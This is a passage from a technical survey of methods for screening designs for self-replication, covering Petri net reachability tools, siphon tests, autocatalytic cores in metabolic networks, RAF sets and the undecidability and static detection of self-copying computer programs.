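Every tool except SMPT ran out of time on at least one net. KReach, which implements Kosaraju's complete algorithm, solved none of them. SMPT is far from the best tool overall, though. In the 2021 contest, an earlier version solved 52% of 45,152 questions, while LoLA solved 85%. But SMPT solved 1,631 questions that LoLA could not.

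In the 2022 contest, SMPT came third, behind Tapaal and ITS-Tools, and made no mistakes. Amat and Dal Zilio (2023) report in *SMPT* that the three tools together answered 50,187 questions, and that all three could answer 41,006 of them. These figures probably overstate how well the tools would do at replication screening. The contest mostly uses nets with bounded counts, and almost 60% of the answers were counterexamples, which random exploration often finds quickly. A screen would have to prove that harmless designs are harmless, often in nets where some counts have no limit, such as the number of bodies in M's pile.

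SMPT can sometimes export the description it found as a certificate that a separate program can check. A regulator could then accept a proof without trusting the tool that produced it.

Amat, Dal Zilio and Le Botlan (2023), in *Leveraging polyhedral reductions for solving Petri net reachability problems*, shrink a net and keep a set of linear equations that relate the smaller net's states to those of the original. They used the method to find which pairs of places can hold tokens at the same time. The analysis was often faster by several orders of magnitude, even when only about a quarter of the places could be removed.

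*Directed Reachability for Infinite-State Systems* (2020) uses the state equation to guide a search for real paths. The equation's smallest solution is never longer than the shortest real path, so it gives a lower bound on the distance to the target, and the search can try the most promising states first. The equation worked best when it allowed fractional steps, which makes it less accurate but much easier to solve. A screen could use this kind of search to help confirm that an alarm is real.

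### The siphon test

All these methods need a particular starting state, but chemists have a test that uses only the list of processes. It comes from work on whether chemical species can die out, so applying it to replication screening is an inference.

The test looks for conservation laws, which are weighted totals that no reaction changes, such as m + c for the machine. The weights must not be negative, and the law's *support* is the set of items with non-zero weight. Deshpande and Gopalkrishnan (2014), in *Autocatalysis in Reaction Networks*, call a set of species *self-replicable* if, from some starting mixture, a sequence of reactions increases the amount of every member, and *drainable* if a sequence decreases the amount of every member.

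A set that contains the support of a conservation law cannot be self-replicable, because increasing every member would increase the conserved total. It cannot be drainable either, because decreasing every member would decrease that total. Deshpande and Gopalkrishnan also prove a partial converse for minimal siphons, which have no smaller siphon inside them: a minimal siphon that contains no such support must be self-replicable or drainable. *Intermediates, Catalysts, Persistence, and Boundary Steady States* (Marcondes de Freitas, Feliu and Wiuf, 2018) combines the two results to show that every siphon contains the support of a conservation law if and only if no siphon is self-replicable or drainable. It is enough to check the minimal siphons.

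One of their examples passes the test. An enzyme E adds a phosphate to a protein, and an enzyme F (here not the feedstock) removes it. The net has three minimal siphons: E with its bound form, F with its bound form, and all the forms of the protein. The total amount in each siphon stays constant, so none of them can multiply. The enzymes are released after they react, as M is in printing, but no reaction makes more of them.

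M fails the test. It has two minimal siphons, and its only conservation law, m + c = constant, involves both of them:

| Minimal siphon | Contains the support of a law? | Can it increase? | Can it decrease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {M} | no | yes, by assembly | no |
| {C} | no | no | yes, by assembly |

The set {C} fails only because controllers can run out, which has nothing to do with copying. A screen can avoid this kind of alarm by checking whether some mix of runs would increase every member of a minimal siphon, a linear problem that a standard solver can handle. The check clears {C} but not {M}.

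The alarm for {M} is correct on the any-copy reading, because M can build another machine, but false for unbounded growth, because five controllers allow at most six machines. The test establishes only that the number of machines can rise from some starting stock. It does not check whether the rise can continue or what is in the workshop, so it would flag {M} even if there were no controllers and M could not make a single copy. The state equation accounts for the stock and gives the correct limit both with five controllers and with none.

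Larger siphons can cause false alarms too. Deshpande and Gopalkrishnan give the example of X → 2Y and 2X → Y. The siphon {X, Y} contains no support of a conservation law, but nothing makes X, so the two species can never increase together. Such cases don't arise in a *consistent* network, where running every reaction at least once, in some combination, restores the original amounts, because any set without a conservation law is then both self-replicable and drainable. M's network is not consistent because nothing takes machines apart.

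Finding the minimal siphons can take a long time in a large network. Marcondes de Freitas and colleagues prove that removing certain intermediates and catalysts doesn't change the test's result. In the phosphate example, this leaves only the two forms of the protein turning into each other. M would have to stay, because a removable catalyst must come out of its reactions unchanged, and assembly increases the number of machines.

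### A replicator that passes

For a screen, the more serious problem is that the siphon test can miss replication. Deshpande and Gopalkrishnan describe a network with just two reactions:

X → 2X and Y → X + Y.

The first reaction copies X, so with enough food X can grow without limit. But {X} is not a siphon, because Y also makes X. The siphons are {Y} and {X, Y}. Both contain Y, whose amount never changes, so every siphon contains the support of a conservation law and the network passes.

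A reversible version of this network, with X ⇌ 2X and Y ⇌ X + Y, disproved a conjecture from Gopalkrishnan's *Catalysis in Reaction Networks* (2011). The conjecture was that, if every reaction in a network can be undone directly or through other reactions, the network has a siphon without a conservation law exactly when it is autocatalytic. The reversible version is autocatalytic by Gopalkrishnan's definition but has no such siphon.

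In a workshop, X could be a self-copying machine and Y a factory that also builds X. Adding the factory would remove the alarm, although the machines would still copy themselves. The siphon test is therefore not a sound screen for replication in general. It can only rule out copying in sets whose members have no other source. A search for autocatalytic cores avoids this gap because it can examine X → 2X without the factory.

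### Unlimited food

So far the model has treated feedstock as unlimited and left it out of the equations. If the workshop has only 100 units, feedstock becomes another item, with count f, and each printing uses one unit. This gives additional conservation laws:

| Processes | Limited feedstock | Unlimited feedstock |
|---|---|---|
| Print bodies, assemble | m + c and m + b + f | m + c |
| Print bodies and controllers, assemble | 2m + b + c + f | none |

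Treating an item as unlimited deletes its row from the stoichiometric matrix. A conservation law then still holds only if it gave that item zero weight. In the first row, m + b + f stops being conserved because printing a body no longer uses up anything the model counts. The law m + c does not involve feedstock, so the limit of six machines remains.

In the second row, the only law involves feedstock. If the workshop starts with one machine, five controllers and 100 units of feedstock, the total 2m + b + c + f stays at 107, so there can be at most 53 machines. With unlimited feedstock, the law and the limit both disappear. The same happens to the original design if someone puts controllers on the food list, because m + c is then no longer constant.

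The siphon test flags {M} in all these cases, whether the workshop has 100 units of feedstock or an endless supply. The amount of food does not affect whether a set without food in it is a siphon, and any law with its support inside that set gives food zero weight.

The food list can still affect the verdict on the whole design. Marcondes de Freitas and colleagues point out that no siphon contains an item with an inflow from outside, or anything that can be made from such items alone. Suppose a machine copies itself from feedstock and can also be assembled from a ready-made kit. If the workshop has a limited number of kits, the set of kits is a siphon that can run out, so the design fails the test. If a cautious analyst assumes that kits are unlimited too, no siphons remain, and the design passes even though the machine copies itself.

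## Metabolic networks: searching for autocatalysis

The siphon test misses items that have another source. Chemists can avoid this problem by searching directly for autocatalysis, in which processes that need certain items make more of those items. Their largest test cases come from metabolism, the reactions that turn a cell's nutrients into energy and building material.

Replication again means unbounded growth, and autocatalysis is the capacity for such growth. An autocatalytic set can keep growing as long as it keeps receiving everything it needs from outside and its losses do not outpace its production.

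### A test on a table of numbers

Suppose a machine M takes in feedstock F and becomes a loaded machine L, which then splits into two machines:

- load: M + F → L
- split: L → 2M

Feedstock never runs out, so it gets no row in the stoichiometric matrix:

| | Load | Split |
|---|---|---|
| M | −1 | +2 |
| L | +1 | −1 |

In 2020 Blokhuis, Lacoste and Nghe turned the standard chemical definition of autocatalysis into two conditions on such a matrix. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2025), in *Enumeration of Autocatalytic Subsystems in Large Chemical Reaction Networks*, state them as follows for a matrix A:

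- There is a list v of positive numbers, one for each process, such that every entry of Av is positive.
- Every column has at least one negative and at least one positive entry.

These are the earlier "productive" and "autonomous" conditions. The first requires that some mix of runs increases every item, and the second that every process both uses and makes a member of the set. Three loadings and two splits satisfy the productive condition here, because M changes by −3 + 4 = +1 and L by 3 − 2 = +1.

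If a loaded machine instead released one machine and a chair, the +2 entry would become +1. Any gain in M would then come with an equal loss in L, so the two could never increase together.

A whole network counts as autocatalytic if someone can delete rows and columns until a matrix with both properties remains. Deleting a row amounts to assuming that the item never runs short. This makes the test cautious about supplies. The machine with five spare controllers shows the effect, once we write its assembly step with an intermediate A, a machine in the middle of assembling another:

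M + B + C → A and A → 2M

Without the rows for bodies and controllers, this table matches the one above, so the test flags the design. It would flag the design even with no controllers. To avoid this alarm, an analyst has to keep a row for every input that is not on the food list.

An autocatalytic core is the smallest kind of autocatalytic matrix. In a core, each process uses exactly one member, and each member is used by exactly one process, which makes cores much easier to find than autocatalytic sets in general. Blokhuis and co-authors sorted cores into five types. The load-and-split machine is type I. In the simplest form of type III, one item turns into two different ones, and each of these turns back into the first. In type V, each of three items turns into the other two.

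A core meets the first condition exactly when the matrix has a positive eigenvalue, which here is a rate at which all the items can grow together in fixed proportion. For the load-and-split machine, the eigenvalue is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If loading and splitting each take an hour on average, the population eventually doubles about every 1.7 hours. But if machines in both states break down at a rate above 0.41 per hour, the population dies out. The matrix test leaves out breakdowns because a process that makes nothing cannot belong to an autocatalytic set. It therefore shows that growth is possible at some rates, which may not be the real ones.

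### Looking for loops first

A much simpler check can clear some designs before anyone searches for cores. It applies to networks without *explicit catalysts*, items that appear on both sides of a single process.

Each member of an autocatalytic set needs a process in the set that makes it, or it could not increase. By the second condition, that process uses a member of the set, which some process in the set must also make. Because the set is finite, tracing backwards in this way eventually leads to an item we have already visited. The path therefore contains a *directed circuit*, a loop of items and processes in which every arrow points the same way. A network without a directed circuit contains no autocatalysis, so it passes the screen.

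A pass also rules out even a single copy. If a machine helps to build another of its kind, directly or through intermediate parts, the steps from the first machine to the second form a loop in the network. Standard algorithms find loops in time proportional to the number of arrows, so checking a network with millions of arrows is practical.

However, the catalysts must be absent from the system itself, not just from the model. Metabolic models usually leave out the enzymes that catalyse their reactions, even though a cell needs enzymes to make its enzymes, so any loop through an enzyme is missing from the model. A machine designer who left the tools out of the process list would likewise hide any loop through a tool.

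Including the tools causes false alarms, since a reusable tool always forms a loop. A machine that prints chairs becomes a busy machine, then a free machine and a chair, then a busy machine again. A second check can remove this kind of alarm. It is an inference from the loop argument, not an established screening method:

1. Put two items in the same group if arrows lead from each to the other.
2. Within each group, look for a process that uses a member and makes at least two.

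If there is no such process, every process that uses a member produces at most one member, so none can increase the number of members. The number can still rise if an outside factory adds members, but then the members are not copying themselves. The chair printer passes because nothing turns a chair back into a machine, so the chair is outside the group. A machine that prints bodies for new machines fails because the body belongs to the same group as the machine.

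### How autogato finds the cores

Most metabolisms would fail both checks, so Golnik and colleagues wrote a program, autogato, that finds the autocatalytic parts. It works in four steps:

1. List the circuits that visit no item or process twice.
2. Combine overlapping circuits into larger candidates, provided each item still goes into only one process and each process still uses only one item along the candidate's arrows.
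3. Test the matrix of each candidate.
4. Keep the autocatalytic candidates that contain no smaller one. These are the cores.

Combining loops is necessary because some cores can't be detected from any single loop. In a type III core, X splits into Y and Z, and each of those turns back into X. The loops through Y and Z each return only one X for each X used, but they share the reaction that splits X, so together they return two. Running the split four times and each conversion three times gives a net gain of two X, one Y and one Z.

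Different combinations of circuits often give the same matrix. A type V core, for example, has five circuits, and 28 combinations of them give the same matrix. Autogato therefore tests each matrix only once. For the smallest metabolism that Golnik and colleagues studied, this reduced 202,206 combined structures to 8,551 matrices. Listing the structures took about 12,500 seconds, while listing the matrices took about 25 seconds, or five with several processors.

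### Four metabolisms

That smallest network models the central carbon metabolism of *E. coli*, with 36 metabolites (the small molecules that the reactions transform) and 71 reactions. It contains 2,021 circuits, of which 158 are autocatalytic. Of the 8,551 matrices, 426 are autocatalytic, and 33 of those are cores. The complete analysis took 17.4 seconds.

One of the 33 was the first reported example of a type IV core. It lies in the pentose phosphate pathway, which rearranges sugars, and it amplifies a three-carbon sugar phosphate called G3P. With the other inputs left out, its reactions are:

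- G3P → E4P + F6P
- E4P → G3P + F6P
- F6P → G3P

E4P and F6P are sugar phosphates with four and six carbons, respectively. One G3P gives one E4P and one F6P. The E4P gives one G3P and a second F6P, and the two F6P give two more G3P, for a total of three G3P. The extra carbon comes from inputs omitted from the list.

When autogato searched only for cores, it found all 33 in 0.34 seconds. An earlier program by Gagrani and co-authors found 31 in 1.69 seconds. It searches for the smallest sets of reactions that contain a core, so it drops any core whose reactions include all those of another core, even when the two amplify different molecules. This makes no difference when screening only for whether a network has any core, but it could matter when screening for whether one particular item can multiply.

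The other three networks are a larger model of *E. coli*, a model of human red blood cells and a model of *Methanosarcina barkeri*, a methane-producing microbe from the archaea. They have too many circuits for a full search, so Golnik and colleagues limited the size of the subsystems.

| Network | Metabolites and reactions searched | Largest subsystem | Matrices found | Autocatalytic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
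| *E. coli*, central metabolism | 36 and 71 | no limit | 8,551 | 426 (5%) |
| *E. coli*, larger model | 622 and 1,142 | 10 metabolites | 2,647,664 | 270,980 (10%) |
| Red cell, carbon metabolism | 69 and 112 | 25 metabolites | 1,258 | 103 (8%) |
| Red cell, fat metabolism | 72 and 135 | 25 metabolites | 1,378,647 | 837 (0.06%) |
| *M. barkeri* | 249 and 402 | 10 metabolites | 1,677,604 | 20,194 (1.2%) |

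The larger *E. coli* search took 1 hour 49 minutes and used 16.9 GB of memory. Of the autocatalytic matrices, 61,903 were cores. A search for cores alone took 4 minutes 5 seconds and used 302 MB. Golnik and colleagues stopped the earlier program after 14 hours. By then it had found 4,700 cores with up to eight metabolites and was taking 20 seconds to find each new one.

Many of these subsystems have a *centre*, an item that lies on every one of their loops. Among the autocatalytic matrices of the small *E. coli* model in which each reaction uses only one member, 53 of 67 have one. A designer facing an alarm could look for such an item, because a change that kept it out of the network would break all the loops at once. (This use of centres is an inference.)

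### Why a clean result would not clear a design

Every core that autogato reports exists in the model. If it finds none in a large network, the design could still be autocatalytic, for two reasons.

The first is the size limit. Even in the small *E. coli* model, some cores have as many as 13 metabolites, so a search limited to ten would have missed them. Size is also a poor guide to how well something replicates. If a modeller describes the loading of our two-stage machine as ten successive steps, the core grows from two items to eleven, and the same search would miss it even though the machine hasn't changed.

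Removing common metabolites is the other reason. Water, carbon dioxide and carriers of energy or electrons take part in so many reactions that they connect almost all metabolites to one another. Golnik and colleagues removed these molecules before the search because they matter little for interpreting autocatalysis and because the larger networks would otherwise take too much computation. The larger *E. coli* model shrank from 1,951 metabolites to 622.

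This error is unsafe for a screen because removing a metabolite before the matrix test can hide the cores that include it. The removal cannot reveal new cores, since the test already allows deleting any row.

Removing ATP, the main energy carrier in cells, from a metabolic network can hide autocatalysis. When a cell breaks down glucose, it uses two ATP molecules early on and makes four later, so ATP helps to produce more ATP. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* cites earlier work that treats ATP as a metabolic replicator. Golnik and colleagues kept ATP in the small *E. coli* model but removed it from the other three.

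Removing an item is justified if it is on the food list, because it arrives from outside, but not merely because it is common. In a factory, the most widely connected items might be screws, batteries and general-purpose robot arms, and a replication screen should find a robot arm that helps to build robot arms.

A size-limited search is therefore closer to testing than to verification, because it can prove an alarm but can't clear a design. A complete search can clear a design, and it took only seconds for a network of 36 metabolites, so it may be practical for designs with a few dozen item types. For larger networks, the loop checks are still sound, but they clear fewer designs.

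### RAF sets and how to find them

Another approach, which grew out of Stuart Kauffman's work on the origin of life, treats catalysts as separate from the ingredients that a reaction uses up. Its central concept is the RAF set, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated". This is a set of reactions that meets two requirements:

- The reactions can build all their ingredients from the food set.
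- Every reaction has a catalyst that is either food or something the set can make.

Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, credit Hordijk and Steel with an algorithm that finds a RAF set, if there is one, in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The algorithm starts with all the reactions and prunes them:

1. Find everything that the remaining reactions can build from food, ignoring catalysts for the moment.
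2. Remove each reaction that lacks an ingredient or has no catalyst among those items.
3. Repeat until nothing more can go.

Suppose the food set contains a and b, and there are three reactions:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| a + b → c | d |
| b + c → d | c |
| c + d → e | g |

Starting from a and b, the reactions can build c, d and e. Nothing makes g, so the third reaction is removed. The other two remain and form a RAF set, because they can still build c and d, the catalysts they need.

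Suppose instead that e catalyses the second reaction. The third reaction is removed first, as before, so e is no longer produced. The second reaction then has no catalyst, so it is removed too, and d is no longer produced. This leaves the first reaction without a catalyst, so it is also removed. No reactions remain, so this network has no RAF set.

If pruning leaves no reactions, this proves that the network contains no RAF set. Any RAF set can build its own ingredients and catalysts, so none of its reactions meets the conditions for removal, and the reactions that remain must include every RAF set in the network.

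In the first version of the example, d catalyses the reaction that makes c, and c is an ingredient of d. The set can only start if c forms slowly without a catalyst or if a little d is already present. Mossel and Steel also define a stricter set, called a CAF, in which every catalyst has to exist before the reaction that needs it. A screen based on CAFs would clear this example, which would be a mistake if c ever formed without a catalyst, so the looser RAF definition is safer.

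### Inhibitors

Mossel and Steel prove that if a network can have both catalysts and inhibitors, which are molecules that block reactions, deciding whether it contains a RAF set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Without inhibitors, adding reactions to a set can only help the others, so two RAF sets always combine into a larger one, and pruning finds the largest. With inhibitors, one set may make a molecule that blocks reactions in the other, and a program may have to try many combinations.

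For screening, there is an easy way around this. With inhibitors, a reaction can run if a catalyst is present *and* no inhibitor is. Ignoring the inhibitors drops the second requirement, so every RAF set of the real network is still a RAF set of the simplified one. If pruning leaves nothing in the simplified network, the real one has no RAF set either. Ignoring inhibitors is therefore a sound over-approximation, and it keeps the fast algorithm. (Mossel and Steel do not discuss screening. This follows from their definition.)

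Pruning without inhibitors can also raise false alarms. If c blocks the first reaction in the example, the two remaining reactions no longer form a RAF set, but pruning still flags them. Whether this alarm is false in practice depends on how strong the inhibitor is, because the definition treats a blocked reaction as impossible, while many real inhibitors only slow a reaction down. An exact search based on this definition could therefore clear a network that replicates slowly.

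### Replicators that a RAF test misses

The RAF test correctly passes the design with five spare controllers, which cannot grow beyond six machines. With M as the catalyst, printing becomes F → B and assembly becomes B + C → M. Feedstock is the only food, so the reactions can build bodies but not controllers. Pruning therefore removes assembly, which leaves printing without a catalyst. If the print head can also make controllers, all three processes survive pruning and the test flags the design.

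The load-and-split machine also grows without limit, but it passes. Loading uses up the machine, so M is an ingredient, and the only process that makes M needs a loaded machine. Nothing can be built from feedstock alone, so pruning removes both processes. The test misses every replicator that needs a copy of itself as an ingredient to get started, including the simplest autocatalytic core. The verdict can also depend on notation. The processes M + B + C → A and A → 2M describe the same assembly step as B + C → M with M as the catalyst, but the RAF test can flag only the second version.

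The test also requires a catalyst for every reaction. If M prints bodies and controllers that snap together into a new machine without help, the assembly reaction has no catalyst, so pruning removes it and then the rest of the network. The remedy is to name a food item as the catalyst of any process that can happen on its own.

A third gap concerns tools that no process makes. A machine might need a mould to copy itself but return the mould undamaged each time, so one mould in the starting stock is enough for unlimited copies. The test still removes the copying process for lack of a catalyst, because the mould is not food and no process produces it.

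An analyst could put the whole starting stock, including the first machine, on the food list. This would close the gaps for the mould and the load-and-split machine, provided the processes that run unaided have a food item as their catalyst. But the test would then flag nearly everything. Five controllers would count as an endless supply, and even the chair printer would form a RAF set, because it makes something new from food with a catalyst that is also food. For screening, a RAF test therefore works best alongside the loop checks, which treat catalysts and ingredients alike as long as the process list includes both.

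### How RAF sets relate to cores

*Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* cites a proof that any RAF set that is not entirely a CAF is autocatalytic in the matrix sense, so an alarm from such a set is a real sign of autocatalysis. The converse is false, since the load-and-split machine is a core but contains no RAF set.

The paper then compares the smallest structures of each kind. An *irreducible* RAF set contains no smaller RAF set, but it can contain many cores. In simulated chemistries of short chains built from two kinds of unit, irreducible RAF sets with about 50 reactions contained up to 5,000 cores each.

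Part of the explanation is that a reaction may have several possible catalysts. RAF theory counts this as one reaction, while the matrix approach counts a separate reaction for each catalyst. Choosing one catalyst per reaction for ten reactions with three possible catalysts each gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of the set. The paper proves that every such version of an irreducible RAF set contains at least one core, except in the trivial case of a single reaction that runs entirely on food. Versions can share cores, so there may be fewer cores than versions.

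Conversely, the paper shows how to construct artificial networks with only one core and any chosen number of irreducible RAF sets. The number of cores is therefore a poor measure of danger. A design with 5,000 cores may have one basic way of copying itself and many interchangeable catalysts, and changing one catalyst might remove none of the cores.

### Which detection problem is NP-complete

Andersen, Flamm and colleagues (2011), in *Maximizing Output and Recognizing Autocatalysis in Chemical Reaction Networks is NP-Complete*, prove a hardness result for a different definition. They ask whether a network has an input molecule x such that

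1. the network cannot make x from the other inputs alone, and
2. if some x goes in, more x can come out.

Reactions run a whole number of times, and everything that enters the network or forms inside it has to be used up or leave.

The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. For example, 26, 30, 32, 35, 38 and 39 can be divided this way, because 26 + 35 + 39 and 30 + 32 + 38 both equal 100. Andersen and colleagues represent each number by a limited supply of one molecule and each group by a limited supply of another. Special reactions take the whole supply for a number at once, so it cannot be shared between groups. The network reaches its maximum output only if the numbers can be grouped as required. Modifying this construction turns the question about output into one about autocatalysis.

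The result does not settle how hard it is to find a core in a matrix, because it uses a different definition. It also seems to depend on supplies being limited. If every input is unlimited, any solution with fractional runs can be multiplied until all the runs are whole numbers, so both conditions become linear problems, which standard solvers handle efficiently. This is an inference from the definition, but it suggests that a screen with an unlimited food set would avoid this difficulty.

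A screen that used the first condition would also have the same gap as the siphon test. A self-copying machine fails the condition if a factory in the network can build it from other inputs, so the definition does not count the machine as autocatalytic. The matrix definition does not have this gap.

### Ordinary metabolism raises the alarm

The metabolic results show that a screen for autocatalysis would often flag metabolisms, including those of cells that cannot reproduce. The clearest example is the mature human red blood cell, which has no nucleus and cannot divide, but whose metabolism contains 940 autocatalytic subsystems within the size limit. Such subsystems make up 8% of the matrices in its carbon metabolism, compared with 5% in the central metabolism of *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. Neither the presence of autocatalysis nor its share of the matrices distinguishes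 a cell that can reproduce from one that cannot.

None of the 33 cores makes a bacterium, because the models contain only metabolites. The type IV core in *E. coli*, for example, makes more G3P, a small sugar phosphate, but a new bacterium also needs DNA, a membrane and thousands of proteins. Golnik and colleagues describe self-replication as a special case of autocatalysis and leave open how many of the subsystems matter biologically. That number depends on which reactions run and what food is available.

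RAF sets are common too, even in random chemistries. Mossel and Steel study a model in which molecules are strings of letters that can join or split, and each string catalyses reactions at random. With two letters and a maximum string length of ten, there are 16,388 possible joining reactions. If the food set is the six strings with one or two letters, and each string catalyses 40 of these reactions on average (about a quarter of one per cent), their theorem gives a probability of more than 99% that the network contains a RAF set. An engineered system with many parts and versatile tools could easily be as well connected.

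The same problem would arise with a repair shop. If its lathes can make parts for lathes, the shop contains autocatalysis, as many ordinary workshops do. An alarm would be correct about the lathes but would not show whether the shop could build another shop.

Mossel and Steel define a narrower property that would help, the *complex* RAF set, which must also make every molecule on at least one list fixed in advance, such as the molecules an organism needs for its metabolism and reproduction. For a device, the list would name all its parts. Pruning is a sound test for this property too, because the reactions left at the end include those of every RAF set. If those reactions cannot make one of the listed parts, no RAF set makes the whole list. The gaps in the RAF test remain, and the list adds another. If the list includes the nameplate, a machine that copies everything except its nameplate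 will pass the screen, so a cautious analyst would list only the parts that a working copy needs.

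## Computer programs that copy themselves

A program can copy itself just by copying a file, which every common operating system has a function for, while a machine that copies itself has to make every part on its list. Since the 1980s, security researchers have tried to detect self-copying programs without running them, so their field has the longest experience of static screening for replication. Here, a program replicates if it makes even one copy that can run.

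### Cohen's contradictory program

Fred Cohen, who began the mathematical study of computer viruses in the 1980s, proved that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it is a virus. His argument assumes that such a procedure exists and constructs a program to defeat it. Call the procedure D. The program V applies D to V's own code and then acts on the answer:

- If D answers "virus", V stops without copying itself.
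- If D answers "not a virus", V copies itself.

Both answers are wrong, so D cannot exist.

The difficulty extends beyond viruses. By Rice's theorem, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) presents it, every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Even adding one to the input is such a property, so no algorithm can recognise all the programs that do this and no others.

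*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) outlines the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to copying. Take any program e and write a new one that runs e in isolation and copies itself if e ever finishes. The new program replicates exactly when e finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nothing can do this. (Strictly, Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes. Two programs can print the same text when only one of them consists of that text, so self-copying is not such a property. The construction works anyway.)

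Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program whose safety nobody can currently settle. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. If the forbidden act is copying itself, the program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742.

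### What the proofs leave open

Cohen's proof rules out a procedure that always answers and is always right, but it doesn't rule out a sound screen, which never clears a replicator but may reject harmless programs. One such screen rejects every program that contains an operation for writing files or sending data. It takes one pass through the code, and it clears a program that only adds two numbers and displays the result. Cohen's proof relies on a program, V, that runs the procedure on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". This screen classifies V as a virus, so V stops without spreading, and the result is a false alarm rather than a missed replicator.

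Some false alarms are unavoidable, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a program that causes one. Suppose a screen clears a program only when it finds evidence that satisfies the screen's rules. The constructed program searches for such evidence about itself and copies itself if it finds any. If the search succeeded, the screen would clear a replicator, which a sound screen never does. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is harmless, but the screen cannot clear it. The program needs to contain little more than the screen's rules, so a sound set of rules n bits long fails to clear some harmless program of about n bits. Adding that program to an approved list creates a new set of rules, which fails to clear another harmless program.

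As with machine M, a single run can prove that a program copies itself. Some programs never copy themselves, but no method can prove this for every such program. Limiting the running time makes the question decidable, although for some programs a checker that is always right takes about as long as running them to the limit.

Pérez-Acle argues that a practical screen needs only a checkable list containing every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Programs in between can go either way. A company might only have to admit the few hundred programs its staff use. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are mostly ones somebody constructs on purpose. This is reassuring for a screen of ordinary software, but less so when designers may want to get past the screen.

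### Replication depends on the surroundings

A virus can be very short if the computer provides the functions it needs to copy itself. Jacob, Filiol and Debar (2009), in *Formalization of malware through process calculi*, mention viruses written as command scripts, which get their own file name from the system and use its copy command. On a computer without these services, the same script would do nothing. Cohen had already proved that for any sequence of symbols there is some Turing machine on which it is a virus. Whether a program is a virus therefore depends on the machine, just as the verdict on a production network depends on its food set.

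Jacob and colleagues describe the program and its surroundings in the Join-Calculus, a notation for processes that send messages over named channels. The surroundings offer services, such as starting a program, and resources, such as files that a program can read, write or run. A program replicates if it sends its own definition to a resource. Replication is *viable* only if running the infected resource produces another copy, a requirement that excludes copies that do nothing.

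A virus needs some way to refer to its own code and some way to copy it. It can contain either of these or borrow it from the system, which gives four classes:

| | Contains a copying routine | Uses the system's copying routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains a reference to itself** | Class I | Class II |
| **Asks the system for the reference** | Class III | Class IV |

All four classes replicate successfully if the system supplies the services they lack and suitable files to infect. Removing the system's copying routine would stop classes II and IV but not the others.

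To detect replication, Jacob and colleagues explore every state that the program and its surroundings can reach together, and check whether the program's definition ever arrives at a resource. This is undecidable in general, but decidable if neither the program nor its surroundings can create new channel names. The proof translates the program and its surroundings into a Petri net with a place for each combination of channel and message. The program can replicate if a token can reach the place that stands for "this program's code, sent to this file". This is a coverability problem, which known algorithms can solve for every Petri net.

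The restriction is severe. The system has a fixed set of files, so the method doesn't cover a program that copies itself into a new file. Services also cannot open a new reply channel for each request, so each service needs a single fixed channel for its answers. The computation takes a lot of time and memory because the algorithm tries every possibility. It was meant to show what is decidable, not to scan real programs.

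Where the restriction holds, the method is exact and therefore sound for the specified surroundings. Over-approximation could probably extend it to an ordinary computer, though this is an inference. An analyst could treat all newly created files as one file and allow every comparison between file names to either succeed or fail. The model would still include every real route to a copy, but it would also produce false alarms, because data written to one new file would seem to be readable from all the others.

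Another approach is to prevent copying instead of detecting it. Jacob and colleagues prove that the only way to guarantee that no program infects a system is to isolate its resources so that programs cannot write to them, even indirectly. This would make most computers nearly useless. As a compromise, they suggest access tokens that work a fixed number of times. If each copy used up a token, a virus would stop when the tokens ran out, as machine M does when it has no controllers left.

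### Tracing a program's own file name

Macedo and Touili (2013), in *Mining malware specifications through static reachability analysis*, look for signs of self-copying in Windows programs. Typically, the program calls one system function to get the name of the file it is running from, and later passes that name to the function that copies files. Many harmless programs use one of these functions or the other, so the sign of self-copying is the *data flow* between them, in which the output of the first call becomes the input of the second.

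To find such flows without running the program, the tool builds a *pushdown system*, a model that records the current position in the program and the contents of its stack. The stack is a pile of values where the program leaves the inputs for each function it calls. Since the pile can grow without limit, the model may have infinitely many reachable states. But a finite automaton, a kind of diagram with finitely many nodes, can describe all of them exactly, and an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time. The tool then works as follows:

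1. Keep only the states in which the program is entering a system function, along with that function's inputs.
2. From each of these calls, compute which other calls can come later.
3. Record a flow if a value that the earlier call produces is an input to the later one.

The model over-approximates the program, so the method up to this point could be part of a sound screen, provided the software that reads the program's machine code builds the model correctly.

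The next step is unsound. Macedo and Touili's tool arranges the flows into trees at most two levels deep and compares them with 1,026 patterns that recur in a training set of 193 malicious files. It does not reject every program with a flow that might copy the program, so one that copies itself through a combination of calls that matches none of these patterns can pass.

However, the tool detected all 983 of the remaining malicious files, which came from 330 families, and flagged none of 250 harmless files. A search for function names alone would have flagged at least 44% of the harmless files, because they called at least one function that also appears in malicious behaviour.

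These results are now mainly of historical interest, and there were reasons for caution even in 2013. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% could still raise no alarms in 250 files. Macedo and Touili also chose the pattern-frequency setting that gave the best detection results, which tends to make a tool look better than it is. All the harmless files came from a fresh installation of Windows XP, so the test provided little evidence about programs that people install later, including those that copy themselves for good reasons.

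### Installers and backup programs

A sound version of the tool would drop the learned patterns and reject any program whose own name or contents might reach a function that writes or sends data. (This is an inference from the method.) It would reject many installers, which often leave a copy of themselves on the disk so that the user can repair or remove the software later. It would also reject backup programs that save the whole disk, because they save themselves along with it.

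If any copying counts as replication, these alarms are correct. Requiring viable copies doesn't help much, because a backup program restored from a backup can make backups again. Requiring unbounded growth doesn't exclude it either, because a backup program that runs daily and never deletes old backups will make more than 1,000 copies of itself in three years.

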